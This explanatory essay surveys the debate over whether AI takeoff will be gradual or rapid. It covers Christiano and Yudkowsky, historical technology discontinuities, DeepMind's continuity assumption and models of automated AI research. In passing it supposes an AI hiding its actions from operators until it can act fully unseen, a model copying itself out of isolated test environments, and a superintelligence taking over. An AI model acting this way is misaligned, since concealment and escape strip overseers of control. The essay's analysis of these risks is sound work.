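# Gradual or Rapid Progress Toward Transformative AI: The Disagreement and How to Structure It

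## What "gradual" and "rapid" mean in this debate

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effect on society is at least comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Forecasters who want a number usually take one from economics. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on AI forecasting at the foundation Open Philanthropy, used the term for AI that makes world output grow by about 20 to 30% a year, roughly ten times the current rate, according to Open Philanthropy's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?*

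Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is defined by what AI can do rather than by its effects. The *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), by Cotra's colleague Tom Davidson, defines it as an AI system, or a collection of them, that can do virtually every cognitive task a human can. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, notes that OpenAI's charter sets a lower bar of "most economically valuable work". The stricter term "strong AGI" means AI that learns, adapts, works autonomously and coordinates at least as well as top humans at nearly every task, and does so faster and more cheaply. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task.

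Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from one specified level of capability or impact to another, much higher one. People who expect transformative AI disagree about whether takeoff will be gradual or rapid. Much of the difficulty in this debate is that they use those two words without a shared starting point, endpoint or unit of measurement.

The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the underlying idea in 1965, arguing that a machine that outdid people at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, and so begin an "intelligence explosion". In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated it on a blog. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected gradual change like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, while Yudkowsky expected a single system to improve itself beyond anyone's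 control. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano restated the gradual side in *Takeoff speeds* (2018), and most later argument starts from there. The labels "gradual" and "rapid" fitted badly even in 2008. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a survey of the terminology, points out that Hanson thought AI could make the world economy double within months. He rejected the idea of one project pulling far ahead of everyone else.

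### Four questions that people run together

Someone who calls AI progress gradual may be talking about when advanced AI arrives, whether capabilities jump along the way, how long takeoff lasts, or how soon the outside world changes.

A timeline is the date by which someone expects AI to reach a stated level, and the date means little without the level. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. These dates are 69 years apart, though one might expect the two events to fall close together.

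Whether progress will jump is a separate question from when transformative AI will arrive. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* counts an advance as a jump, or discontinuity, when it pushes some measure of progress well above what the past trend would predict, and sizes the jump in years of progress at the old rate. If a test score has been rising by two points a year and one new system adds twenty, that is a ten-year jump. The weakness of this definition is that the result depends on which past trend is chosen. The industrial revolution can be called continuous because world output over the last 10,000 years fits a single accelerating curve quite well, but it looks like an explosion when compared only with the centuries just before it.

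The length of a takeoff depends on where the measurement starts and stops. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured from roughly human-level AI to AI vastly beyond the combined intellect of humanity. He called takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes, hours or days. Many people who now say they expect a slow takeoff mean one that takes years, which is moderate in Bostrom's scheme.

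Davidson separates "capabilities takeoff", the speed at which AI improves, from "impact takeoff", the speed at which its effects grow, and he thinks either can be faster than the other. Regulation and safety concerns could keep very capable AI out of the economy for decades. Or delays to adoption could shrink as systems improve, so that the world changes faster than the technology. Diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use by people and organisations, connects the two. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045, predictions that could both be right.

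The main positions in the debate mostly answer different questions from this list. The continuity view is that AI capability will rise without large jumps, whether quickly or slowly. The research-feedback view is that progress will speed up sharply once AI automates AI research, through a loop called recursive self-improvement in which AI does the research that produces better AI. If better algorithms can drive this acceleration without more computing hardware, the result is a software intelligence explosion. The slow-diffusion view is that AI's effects will take decades to unfold because people and organisations change slowly. These views are logically compatible. One person could believe that capability will rise smoothly, that automated research will make the rise very steep, and that society will still take decades to use the results. A real conflict requires a crux, which is a claim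 that two people disagree about and whose resolution would change at least one person's conclusion.

### The trouble with "slow takeoff"

Christiano called his own expectation "slow takeoff", meaning that weaker AI systems would have transformed the world before anyone built powerful AGI. Many people thought the phrase meant a takeoff that lasts longer by the calendar. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes how its writer made this mistake for a long time and worries that policymakers will make it too.

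Smooth progress can bring AGI sooner, which is the effect the essay's title refers to. Suppose, with invented figures, that AGI is twenty years of research away at today's pace. If AI doesn't help with that research until the very end, AGI arrives in twenty years. If AI instead raises the pace to one and a half times today's after five years, and to three times today's after ten, the same research takes twelve and a half years, because each generation of AI helps to build the next. Davidson and *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* reach the same conclusion, provided that the difficulty of building AGI is the same in both cases.

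Yudkowsky would not grant the condition. In Yudkowsky and Christiano's *Comments on "Takeoff Speeds"* (2021), he called it disingenuous to say that slow takeoff means a larger impact sooner, since people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the large impact to come later, counting from the present. The two sides also disagree about when superintelligence will come within reach. Cotra, whose view is closer to Christiano's, concedes that anyone who expects a slower takeoff probably also expects a longer wait for the first milestone. Slow takeoff can still mean an earlier impact for any one estimate of the difficulty, but the people who expect it tend to think the job is harder, and so expect the impact later.

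Progress can be continuous and still be fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which rises only slightly from one millimetre to the next but is still steep. In Planned Obsolescence's *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, Davidson argues that AI could go from expert level at AI research to overwhelming superiority over humans in less than a year without a break in the trend, because AIs doing the research would speed up the trend itself.

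One commenter under the LessWrong essay described a hypothetical takeoff that is smooth, short and distant. If training superintelligence takes 10³⁴ arithmetic operations and training the first transformative systems takes 3 × 10³³, both could be a long way off but only a year apart.

The essay proposed "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", as replacements. Other commenters doubted that any pair of words would work, because "slow takeoff" can mean more than ten years to one person and more than six months to another. They preferred to name a start and a finish and say how long it will take to get from one to the other. That seems the better advice, and the measures below are attempts to follow it or to find something less arbitrary.

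### Three measures

Christiano measures takeoff by world output. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first. If output never doubles within a year, *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* calls that "no takeoff". Growth of 3% a year doubles output in about 23 years, while doubling it in four years requires growth of about 19% a year.

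Davidson restates the idea as a ratio between successive doubling times. He calls a ratio of 2 or less slow and a ratio of 4 or more fast. He estimates that every doubling of world output since 1913 has had a ratio below 2, and that the four doublings between 1100 and 1913 had ratios between 2 and 3. A fast takeoff in this sense would therefore be a sharper acceleration than the industrial revolution.

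Output is attractive as a measure because it is a public statistic, but it leaves out a good deal. In 2021, Yudkowsky mainly expected growth to stay near 5% a year until a superintelligence abruptly killed everyone. He was willing to count an AI's consumption of the solar system as the first one-year doubling, which makes his view "fast" by Christiano's test, but he complained that the wording did not convey what he thought. Output can also lag behind capability because of a bottleneck, a slow step that limits the whole process no matter how fast the others become. In Davidson's growth model, if physical capital and technology stay fixed, even unlimited cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold.

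For that reason Davidson prefers to measure capability. His main measure starts the clock when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and stops it when AI could readily automate all of them. Most of the words in it need explaining:

- A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could in principle do remotely, or that the human brain does. For a plumber this includes working out what is wrong and choosing each action, though not the physical turning of the wrench.
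- The percentages weight each task by the money people earned doing it in 2020. A task that accounts for a tenth of all earnings counts as 10%, however many or few people do it.
- "Readily" means that adapting the AI and the workflow would be profitable, and that organisations could do it within a year if they made it a priority.
- To automate a task, AI must be able to run in enough copies to replace all the people who do it. One brilliant system that nobody can afford to copy does not count.

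The measure concerns what AI could do, so slow adoption by firms doesn't affect it. Davidson admits that nobody can straightforwardly observe this quantity. The length of takeoff also depends on the starting point. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he also measures takeoff from 20% to 100% of the tasks in AI research alone. This estimate is longer because he expects AI to be able to do 20% of the tasks in AI research before it can do 20% of those in the whole economy.

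Cotra looks at physical technology instead. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, she defines one year of progress as the average yearly improvement that scientists and engineers have made in things like batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft over roughly the last twenty years. She then supposes that AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work in those fields in 2028, and asks how many years of progress each calendar year would bring after that.

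On the fast view, physical technology advances little while AI is improving its own software, and then makes centuries' worth of progress within months, weeks or days. On the slow view, AI must first automate the physical side of its own production, including chips, so the acceleration is more gradual, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt the danger of AI hold neither view, and think automated science would speed research up modestly or merely keep it from slowing down.

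Her measure avoids arguments over where AGI ends and superintelligence begins. It also captures the jump that people outside the AI companies would experience on the fast view, which a graph of AI capability would miss because capability rises steeply but smoothly throughout. But its unit requires judgement. There are no official statistics on years of progress in spacecraft, and two experts could disagree widely about how many had gone by.

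### One takeoff, two verdicts

The figures below are invented to show how far the measures can diverge. World output is set at 100 at the end of year 1.

| Year | Growth in world output | Output at year's end | Share of cognitive tasks AI could do at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 100 | 20% |
| 2 | 10% | 110 | 60% |
| 3 | 20% | 132 | 100% |
| 4 | 25% | 165 | 100% |
| 5 | 30% | 215 | 100% |
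| 6 | 100% | 429 | 100% |

From the start of year 2 to the end of year 5, output multiplies by 1.1 × 1.2 × 1.25 × 1.3, or about 2.1. This takeoff is slow by Christiano's measure, because a complete four-year doubling comes before the first one-year doubling, in year 6.

By Davidson's main measure, the time between AI being able to do a fifth of the world's cognitive work and being able to do all of it, the takeoff lasts two years, which most people would call fast. The growth rates in the output column also suggest a fast takeoff. Assuming 3% growth in the decades beforehand, the doubling time falls from about 23 years to just under four, a ratio of roughly 6, well above Davidson's threshold of 4 for a fast takeoff. These figures don't show whether the takeoff is fast by Cotra's measure, because output could grow at these rates through the mass production of existing designs or through many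 new ones.

The example passes Christiano's test but doesn't match the expectation behind it, which was that weaker AI would radically transform the world before AGI arrived. In the table, AGI arrives at the end of year 3, when output is only about a third higher than at the start. More than two thirds of the increase in the four-year doubling comes after that.

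## The case that AI capability will rise without large jumps

Christiano's test for a slow takeoff uses world output, but his reasons for expecting one are more about how companies pursue profit. He argues that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that will already have had nearly as large an effect on the world.

Christiano's 2018 essay, which Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discuss point by point, makes a version of this argument in terms of money. Suppose a company could raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world. Six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been worth someone's while to raise half as much and train an AI that could "merely radically transform the world", for six months of enormous profits. With many teams looking for such opportunities, it would be strange if they all passed this one up.

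Christiano thinks sudden improvements are easy in a field that has received little money and hard in one where an industry has been at work for years. AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, played Go far better than earlier trends suggested any program would. Christiano attributes this to a large lab entering a field where a single programmer could hold the record, and he says that even then the jump amounted to only a few years of progress. He admitted that he didn't know the history of computer Go in much detail. He expects companies to have invested trillions of dollars in AI by the time it becomes transformative, which would leave no similar opportunity for a sudden jump.

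He also described conditions that would make him expect more sudden progress. If the field had spent $100 billion on research in its whole history and then spent $1 trillion in a single year, his view would move towards Yudkowsky's. If people refused to use AI to speed up AI research and then one day changed their minds, he thinks a hard takeoff would be very likely. According to Astral Codex Ten, he puts the overall chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

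### Nearly the same technology, far less effect

Yudkowsky accepts that a slightly worse AI will come first, but denies that it will have nearly the same effect. An hour before the first nuclear pile in Chicago could sustain a chain reaction, it was almost able to, but nobody could have run a power station on it. Similarly, nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that had 95% of Bitcoin's ideas and 10% of its transactions.

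Some of his examples concern obstacles outside the technology. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes very little if approval takes years. Others concern incentives. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators has a reason to wait to act until it can hide everything, so a small gain in ability could completely change its behaviour.

The vaccine and concealment examples count against Christiano's forecast about world output. They count much less against the continuity view itself, because in both cases capability could rise steadily while its effects arrived all at once. The nuclear pile is a stronger objection to that view, because the useful capability itself appears suddenly. Yudkowsky thinks general intelligence also appears suddenly, and his main evidence is the difference between chimpanzees and humans.

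Astral Codex Ten notes that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees, and again from chimpanzees to humans. The first increase made little difference to the world, but the second led to language, mathematics and spaceships. If AI follows the same pattern, developers could go through many rounds of modest improvement before one that transforms the world.

Christiano replies that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and reproducing as chimpanzees, not for doing science, so a simple change that would have made them much better at technology could go unused for a very long time. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, compares this to a company that designs brilliant products for years without a sales department. When it opens one, sales go from nearly nothing to millions overnight, but only because the boss had overlooked something obvious. AI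 companies, by contrast, are trying to make their systems useful, and would take an easy tenfold improvement as soon as they could.

Yudkowsky grants that the curve may look different when developers aim for generality. But he objects that Christiano has only explained away a counterexample, without offering evidence that AI progress will be smooth. Natural selection shaped human brains for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans, and the same brains can also build nuclear plants. So at least one design is good at a huge range of things it wasn't selected for, and evolution reached it from something like a chimpanzee with fairly few genetic changes.

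That seems right, but it shows only that such a design exists and is close to a much weaker one. It doesn't show that people looking for it would reach it in one step, without half-working versions on the way. The speed of the transition is also open to interpretation. It took about seven million years, which is 1.4% of the time since animal life diversified in the Cambrian period. The same percentage of the history of AI research is about one year. Alexander, who made this calculation, called the comparison forced, and Christiano persuaded him not to give the chimpanzee example much weight.

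### An ingredient that few people are working on

Competition smooths out progress only when developers are pursuing the same method. Yudkowsky thinks the decisive system could come from an obscure part of the AI industry, where somebody invests a billion dollars before anybody else has invested a hundred million. In that case, nobody would have built a slightly worse version six months earlier, because nobody else would have thought the method worth the money.

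Christiano doubts that a technique could make AI better at solving problems in general without helping with the things people already use machine learning for, because companies use much the same methods for everything. If the technique does help with those things, someone should notice it while it is still weak. He agrees that a single project can leap forward by learning a trick it had been missing, but says that the leading projects have already used the easy tricks.

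Yudkowsky's counterexamples include the transformer, the neural network design behind modern language models, and AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. He said AlphaFold 2's performance had shocked specialists even after the first AlphaFold had shocked them. Christiano offered little in reply. He said he had no idea what AlphaFold 2 was good for or how many people worked on the problem, and guessed that its value was small. By his own standard, a result should surprise him when it is worth far more than the research that went into it, but neither man had the figures to check whether AlphaFold 2 met that test.

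The competition argument is therefore strong for methods companies already know to be valuable, but weaker for ideas whose value nobody can see until they work. More money and more researchers make it less likely that everyone will miss such an idea, but can't rule that out.

### Jumps in the history of technology

If competition smooths out progress, large jumps should be rare in other technologies too. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, substantially updated in 2020) is the most thorough attempt to check this. The researchers collected inventions that looked like sudden leaps and found historical data on some measure that each might have affected. This gave them 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the size of ships to deaths from syphilis.

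For each point in a trend, they extrapolated the earlier progress, usually as a straight line or an exponential curve, and calculated how many years early the new point had arrived. They called a jump moderate if the point was 10 to 100 years early and large if it was more than 100 years early. They called a jump robust if they judged the earlier trend clear enough that the new point fell outside any plausible continuation of it.

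They found 88 jumps of at least ten years in 20 of the 38 trends, and 39 of these jumps were large. Much of the data was too sparse or noisy for a jump to mean much. Only ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust.

| Event | What jumped | Size in years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| Steamship *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Size of ships | About 400 |
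| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
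| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The ceramic YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material conducts without resistance | 140 |

In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) concluded that jumps were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common". On average, a trend had about a one in a thousand chance of a large, robust jump in any given year, but such jumps accounted for 14% of all progress in the data. The researchers chose trends they suspected contained jumps, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than to an estimate for technology in general.

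The jumps cluster in things that people weren't mainly trying to improve. Sixteen of the trends tracked what AI Impacts called product features, which are desirable qualities other than the product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship. These averaged 4.6 jumps each, against 0.7 for the other 22. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, believed in building one that large, and it ran at a loss for years. Nuclear weapons released vastly more energy per kilogram than any earlier explosive, but it isn't clear that they released more energy per dollar.

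This pattern fits Christiano's reply about chimpanzees, in which he said that sudden change happens in qualities nobody is optimising. But it is only suggestive, since Grace listed how effort affects the smoothness of a trend among the questions her group had yet to answer.

Fifteen of the 38 trends sped up or slowed down abruptly at some point, and in fourteen of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the Djoser pyramid was the first of five record-breaking pyramids in about a century. If AI capability did jump, this pattern would be a reason to expect further fast progress afterwards, although Grace described the finding as a quick observation that needed checking.

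The record makes a jump equal to a century of progress look unlikely, but it is less reassuring if a ten-year jump would be large enough to matter. In AI, ten years of progress at the recent rate is roughly the difference between AlphaGo and the systems of 2026. AI Impacts would call a jump of that size moderate, and 16 of its 38 trends contained a robust jump at least that large.

Only two of the trends concerned AI. Ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018 contained no jump of ten or more years' worth of progress. Neither did error rates in an image-recognition contest, though AI Impacts had only two years of earlier data for those. AI Impacts has said that it has seen no convincing argument that AI is more likely to jump than other technologies, but it calls the question open.

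### DeepMind's assumption of approximate continuity

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from AGI. One of the plan's five core assumptions is "approximate continuity", which means that general AI capabilities will rise fairly smoothly and predictably as computing power, data and research effort increase, with no large jumps relative to those inputs.

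Much of DeepMind's safety plan depends on capability rising smoothly. If it does, the company can test its safety methods on each generation of models and discover its mistakes as they begin to matter. It can prepare for the abilities that could plausibly appear over the next few increases in scale and leave more powerful ones for later. For example, it could strengthen its isolated test environments before any model can copy itself out of them. If arbitrarily powerful abilities could appear at any moment, the company would have to defend against all of them in advance, which Shah and colleagues consider economically infeasible.

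They can tolerate some surprises, as long as no model goes from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably in a single step. Surprises must also be rare enough for the company to deal with at reasonable expense, and confined to narrow abilities. A model that suddenly becomes excellent at one thing will probably still lack other skills it would need to carry out a complicated and dangerous plan.

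They support the assumption with four claims. The first is that large jumps are rare in fields where people are working hard on improvement, for which they cite the AI Impacts research. They explain that thousands of researchers working on a problem will divide it into many smaller ones. If progress requires solving all of the smaller problems, a breakthrough on one leaves the others as bottlenecks. If the solutions can substitute for one another, progress is the sum of many contributions, and a single large one has little effect on the total. They make an exception for a radically new way of building AI, which would force them to rethink the plan, but they know of no alternative close to competing with current methods.

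Their second claim is that general ability, as measured across many tasks, hasn't tended to jump. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's error in predicting text falls along a smooth power law as computing power grows, so that every tenfold increase cuts the error by about the same fraction. Results on broad tests are less regular. Owen found in 2024 that one could predict overall scores on two large collections of tasks, after a tenfold increase in computing power, with an error of up to 20 percentage points, which leaves room for large surprises. Gadre and colleagues did better, predicting a model's average error rate across 17 tasks to within one percentage point from experiments that used a twentieth of its computing power. All these studies date from 2024 or earlier, so they don't cover the steep rises on some benchmarks in 2026.

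The third claim is that performance on a single task sometimes jumps, but rarely dramatically. Shah and colleagues searched for cases in which a larger model went from guessing to more than 90% accuracy and found only a few. They describe two, one on arithmetic word problems and one on a test built to trip up language models. Both involved increasing computing power by a factor of about ten or more, which is an unusually big step between one model and the next.

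Some jumps may also come from how researchers score models. Suppose an answer is ten symbols long and a model gets credit only if every symbol is right. If it gets each symbol right 70% of the time, independently, its score is 0.7^10, or about 3%. At 90% per symbol the score is 35%, and at 99% it is 90%. Accuracy per symbol rises steadily, but the published score stays near zero and then rises sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues found that most apparent cases of sudden ability in one large collection of tests involved all-or-nothing scoring, and that the curves became smoother when they gave partial credit.

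### The right measure

Yudkowsky objects that one can always look back over the history of an invention and find something that changed gradually, but people living through it may not know what that something is. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander illustrates this with an AI whose IQ triples every year, but which researchers can measure only vaguely. Every year looks the same on the right graph, but someone publishes a paper in a minor journal in the year the AI's IQ goes from 5 to 15, and society is transformed in the year it goes from 66 to 200.

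Shah and colleagues concede much of this. They write that choosing the smoother measure may be hindsight, since researchers often identify it only after an ability has surprised them. People also usually care about the all-or-nothing result, because a program that is 95% correct may not run. Experiments that vary only a model's size also leave out other ways its abilities can improve. A new way of prompting a model or connecting it to tools can raise its abilities cheaply. If someone outside the company that built the model discovers such a method, it could improve systems that are already in public use and that passed their safety tests without it.

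The evidence from scaling gives DeepMind reasonable grounds to expect that the next model will be somewhat better on average, but much weaker grounds for predicting which particular abilities it will have. Predicting the average may be enough for the safety plan, provided that no single ability is dangerous without the others.

### Thresholds

The fourth claim is that specific proposals for how AI might jump are unconvincing. Shah and colleagues take most seriously the idea of a threshold effect, in which many new abilities might arrive together once a model can reason coherently for long enough. They compare this with chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. This technique helps only models above a certain size, but its average benefit grows smoothly beyond that point. They also argue that other technologies have thresholds, yet jumps in those technologies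 are rare.

The history of those technologies makes the objection stronger than this suggests. As Grace explains, aeroplanes became faster almost every year after 1903, but none could fly the 1,600 or so miles across the Atlantic until 1919. The transatlantic speed record then roughly quadrupled, because it reflected all those years of improvement at once. Ballistic missiles had to produce a jump for a similar reason. They coast for most of their flight, so a missile can cross the Atlantic only if it reaches about 7,000 knots, a speed hundreds of years ahead of the trend set by ships and planes.

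The argument that large jumps are rare still holds if AI has about as many important thresholds as other technologies. People who expect a jump think it has more, and most often they have in mind the point at which AI can improve itself. We can't tell from history who is right about that. History does give the continuity side some support, since Grace points out that anyone tracking rocket speeds in the 1950s could have predicted the missile jump. But that forecaster would also have known the width of the Atlantic, and nobody has a comparable figure for AI.

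### Continuous in what?

The continuity view does not imply that people will have much time. Shah and colleagues make no assumption about how fast AI will progress in calendar time, and they think it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030. They see a significant chance that once AI can do expert-level AI research, capability will appear to make a large jump when plotted against calendar time. They would still call this continuous, because research effort would have risen just as sharply. If AI systems did ten years' worth of research in a month and produced ten years' worth of progress, capability would be on trend relative to research effort. The people responsible for safety would still have had only a month, which is why Shah and colleagues expect them to hand much of their own work to AI.

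Gradual progress, as Christiano describes it, can also be fast. In the exchange with Yudkowsky, he described AI progress whose doubling time shrinks continuously, from twelve months to six and then to three. If the doubling time kept halving, any number of doublings would take less than two years in total.

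## The case that automated AI research will make progress rapid

On the research-feedback view, recursive self-improvement will make the doubling time keep shrinking. As AI takes on more of the tasks that researchers do now, a company gets more research done, which produces better AI that can take on still more of those tasks.

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a study for the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson make the case for rapid progress using only ordinary improvements in software, with no sudden jumps. They define software as everything in AI except the hardware, including algorithms, training data and the programs that let a model use tools.

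The loop has some effect before AI can do all of the research. If AI handles 95% of the work, human researchers can spend all their time on the other 5%, twenty times as much as before.

Once AI can do all the work, the number of researchers could become enormous. Training a leading model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so after training, a company can use the same chips to run a great many copies. For the models of 2025, Eth and Davidson put the number at probably hundreds of thousands, and they expected many millions within a few years. The number rises because a company with a hundred times as much computing power for training would typically make the model ten times larger and train it on ten times as much data. Each copy then needs ten times as much computing power to run, so the chips that trained the model can run ten times as many copies as before.

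Each copy might do less work than a human researcher, though. If the first fully capable systems need thousands of seconds of thought to match one second of an expert's, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. Eth and Davidson think falling costs would remove this disadvantage within months or a few years.

### The feedback equation

More researchers don't guarantee faster progress, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. The first two papers make it efficient enough for the same hardware to run two copies. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the two copies need three months to write the next six, and four copies then need four and a half months to write eighteen. Progress slows down even though the workforce keeps doubling.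 But if each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, progress speeds up, with the first doubling taking two months, the second one and a half, and the third just over one.

A standard equation from growth economics describes the same contest:

dS/dt = c · R · S^(1−β)

Here S is the level of software, R is research effort, c is a constant and dS/dt is the rate at which software improves. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of S takes 2^β times as much research as the one before.

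Most people in the debate use the inverse, r = 1/β, which is the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done doubles. A high r means that more research still improves software substantially.

At first R consists mostly of people. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the software level doubles the amount of research AI can do, so R is proportional to S. The equation becomes dS/dt = k · S^(2−β), where k is another constant, and the growth rate of software is k · S^(1−β). As software improves, this growth rate rises if r is above 1, because β is then below 1, and falls if r is below 1. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r−1) times as long as the one before.

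The first doubling in the table takes six months, roughly Eth and Davidson's estimate of how long AI software took to double in efficiency in 2025.

| r | 1st doubling (months) | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.0 | 7.1 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 12.0 | 44 |
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 30 |
| 1.2 | 6.0 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 24 |
| 3 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 15 |

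Five doublings make software 32 times better. At r = 1.2 the equation reaches infinity after about 55 months, which can't happen, so r must fall as software approaches the best that the hardware can run. Christiano's example, in which each doubling takes half as long as the last, would require β to be zero, meaning that ideas never got harder to find.

Whether r is above 1 determines what happens in the long run, but the starting speed matters at least as much for the first few doublings. Eth and Davidson guess that a huge AI workforce could shorten the first doubling to about a month. From there, even r = 0.7 gives roughly a thirtyfold improvement in just under a year, although each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. They think this is perhaps similar to a year of AI progress in 2025, including gains from better and more plentiful chips, but it would happen when AI was already extremely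 capable.

The equation also assumes that ten researchers achieve as much in one month as one researcher does in ten. Real researchers duplicate each other's work and wait for each other's results. Accounting for this would bring both the fast and the slow cases closer to steady exponential growth.

### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI research is automated, because humans have been improving software for decades. They divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Software is more efficient when it needs less computing power to reach the same level of performance. Eth and Davidson measure research effort mainly by counting researchers. The research group Epoch made the first five estimates below, and Eth and Davidson made the last one.

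| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, in amount of data needed | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

They regard image recognition as the most relevant of Epoch's five fields, because it uses the same kind of neural networks as language models and its data concern computing power. To measure research effort in that field, Epoch counted the people who wrote papers on both computer vision and deep learning. Its 5th to 95th percentile range for r is 0.8 to 2.4. The estimate of 4 in the last row is much cruder. It comes from dividing the typical algorithm's 28% annual efficiency gain by the roughly 7% annual growth in the number of American programmers and computer science graduates.

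Eth and Davidson then adjust their estimate of r upwards. Including the improvements companies make to models after the main training run might double it, and including new abilities that don't show up in efficiency figures might double it again. Their best guess for r is about 1 to 4, "though with high uncertainty".

The image-recognition data alone don't show whether r is above or below 1. The estimate is clearly above 1 largely because of the upward adjustments, which are rough judgements. Epoch's data also measure the compute needed to train a system, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the compute needed to run each one. This may not matter much, since OpenAI found that the two fell at almost the same speed in image recognition.

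The value of r when AI takes over research could also be lower than it is today. Eth and Davidson see no reason to expect the ceiling to be just above human level. They estimate that a person's brain performs about 10²⁴ operations between birth and adulthood, while companies were training AI systems with close to 10²⁶ operations in 2025. This shows that much more efficient learning is possible, but not that researchers will find it quickly.

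### Davidson's 2023 model

Two years before the Forethought study, Davidson built a broader model in which chips and spending grow along with software. He defined effective compute as the efficiency of software multiplied by the computing power of the largest training run. His best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them.

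In Davidson's model, AI does more of the work in AI research as effective compute rises, which makes effective compute rise faster. Davidson expected that by the time AI could do a fifth of the world's cognitive tasks, it would be speeding up AI research by a factor of at least 1.3, and possibly more than 1.8. In his simulations, automation shortened takeoff by a factor of about 2.5.

Assuming that AGI arrives by 2100, he gave these probabilities for the length of takeoff, measured from when AI can do 20% of tasks to when it can do all of them.

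| Length of takeoff | Tasks in the whole economy | Tasks in AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 10% | not given |
| Under 1 year | 25% | 10% |
| Under 3 years | 50% | 30% |
| Under 10 years | 80% | 70% |

These odds depended heavily on how hard AGI would be to build. Davidson's median estimate was that training AGI with 2020 algorithms would take 10³⁶ operations. If it took about 10³¹, he would have put the chance of a takeoff lasting less than a year at 40%.

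His model originally put AGI at about 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed, and with the newer data it gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

### *AI 2027* and the forecasts that followed

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group founded by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, is best known for a scenario that follows the feedback loop month by month. In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), an imaginary company called OpenBrain fully automates coding and then builds superintelligence, all during 2027. The scenario has one ending in which the race continues and another in which it slows down. The writers later noted that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI and that their median dates were somewhat later.

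In the calculations behind the scenario, each doubling of AI's boost to research took about 70% as long as the one before. The feedback equation gives the same pattern when r is 2.

The group rebuilt its model in December 2025 and found that the old one had overestimated the effect of AI on research before coding was fully automated. The old model had implicitly assumed that software wouldn't get harder to improve, and a programming error had also exaggerated AI's contribution in that period. With the settings chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, the predicted date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from giving early automation a smaller effect.

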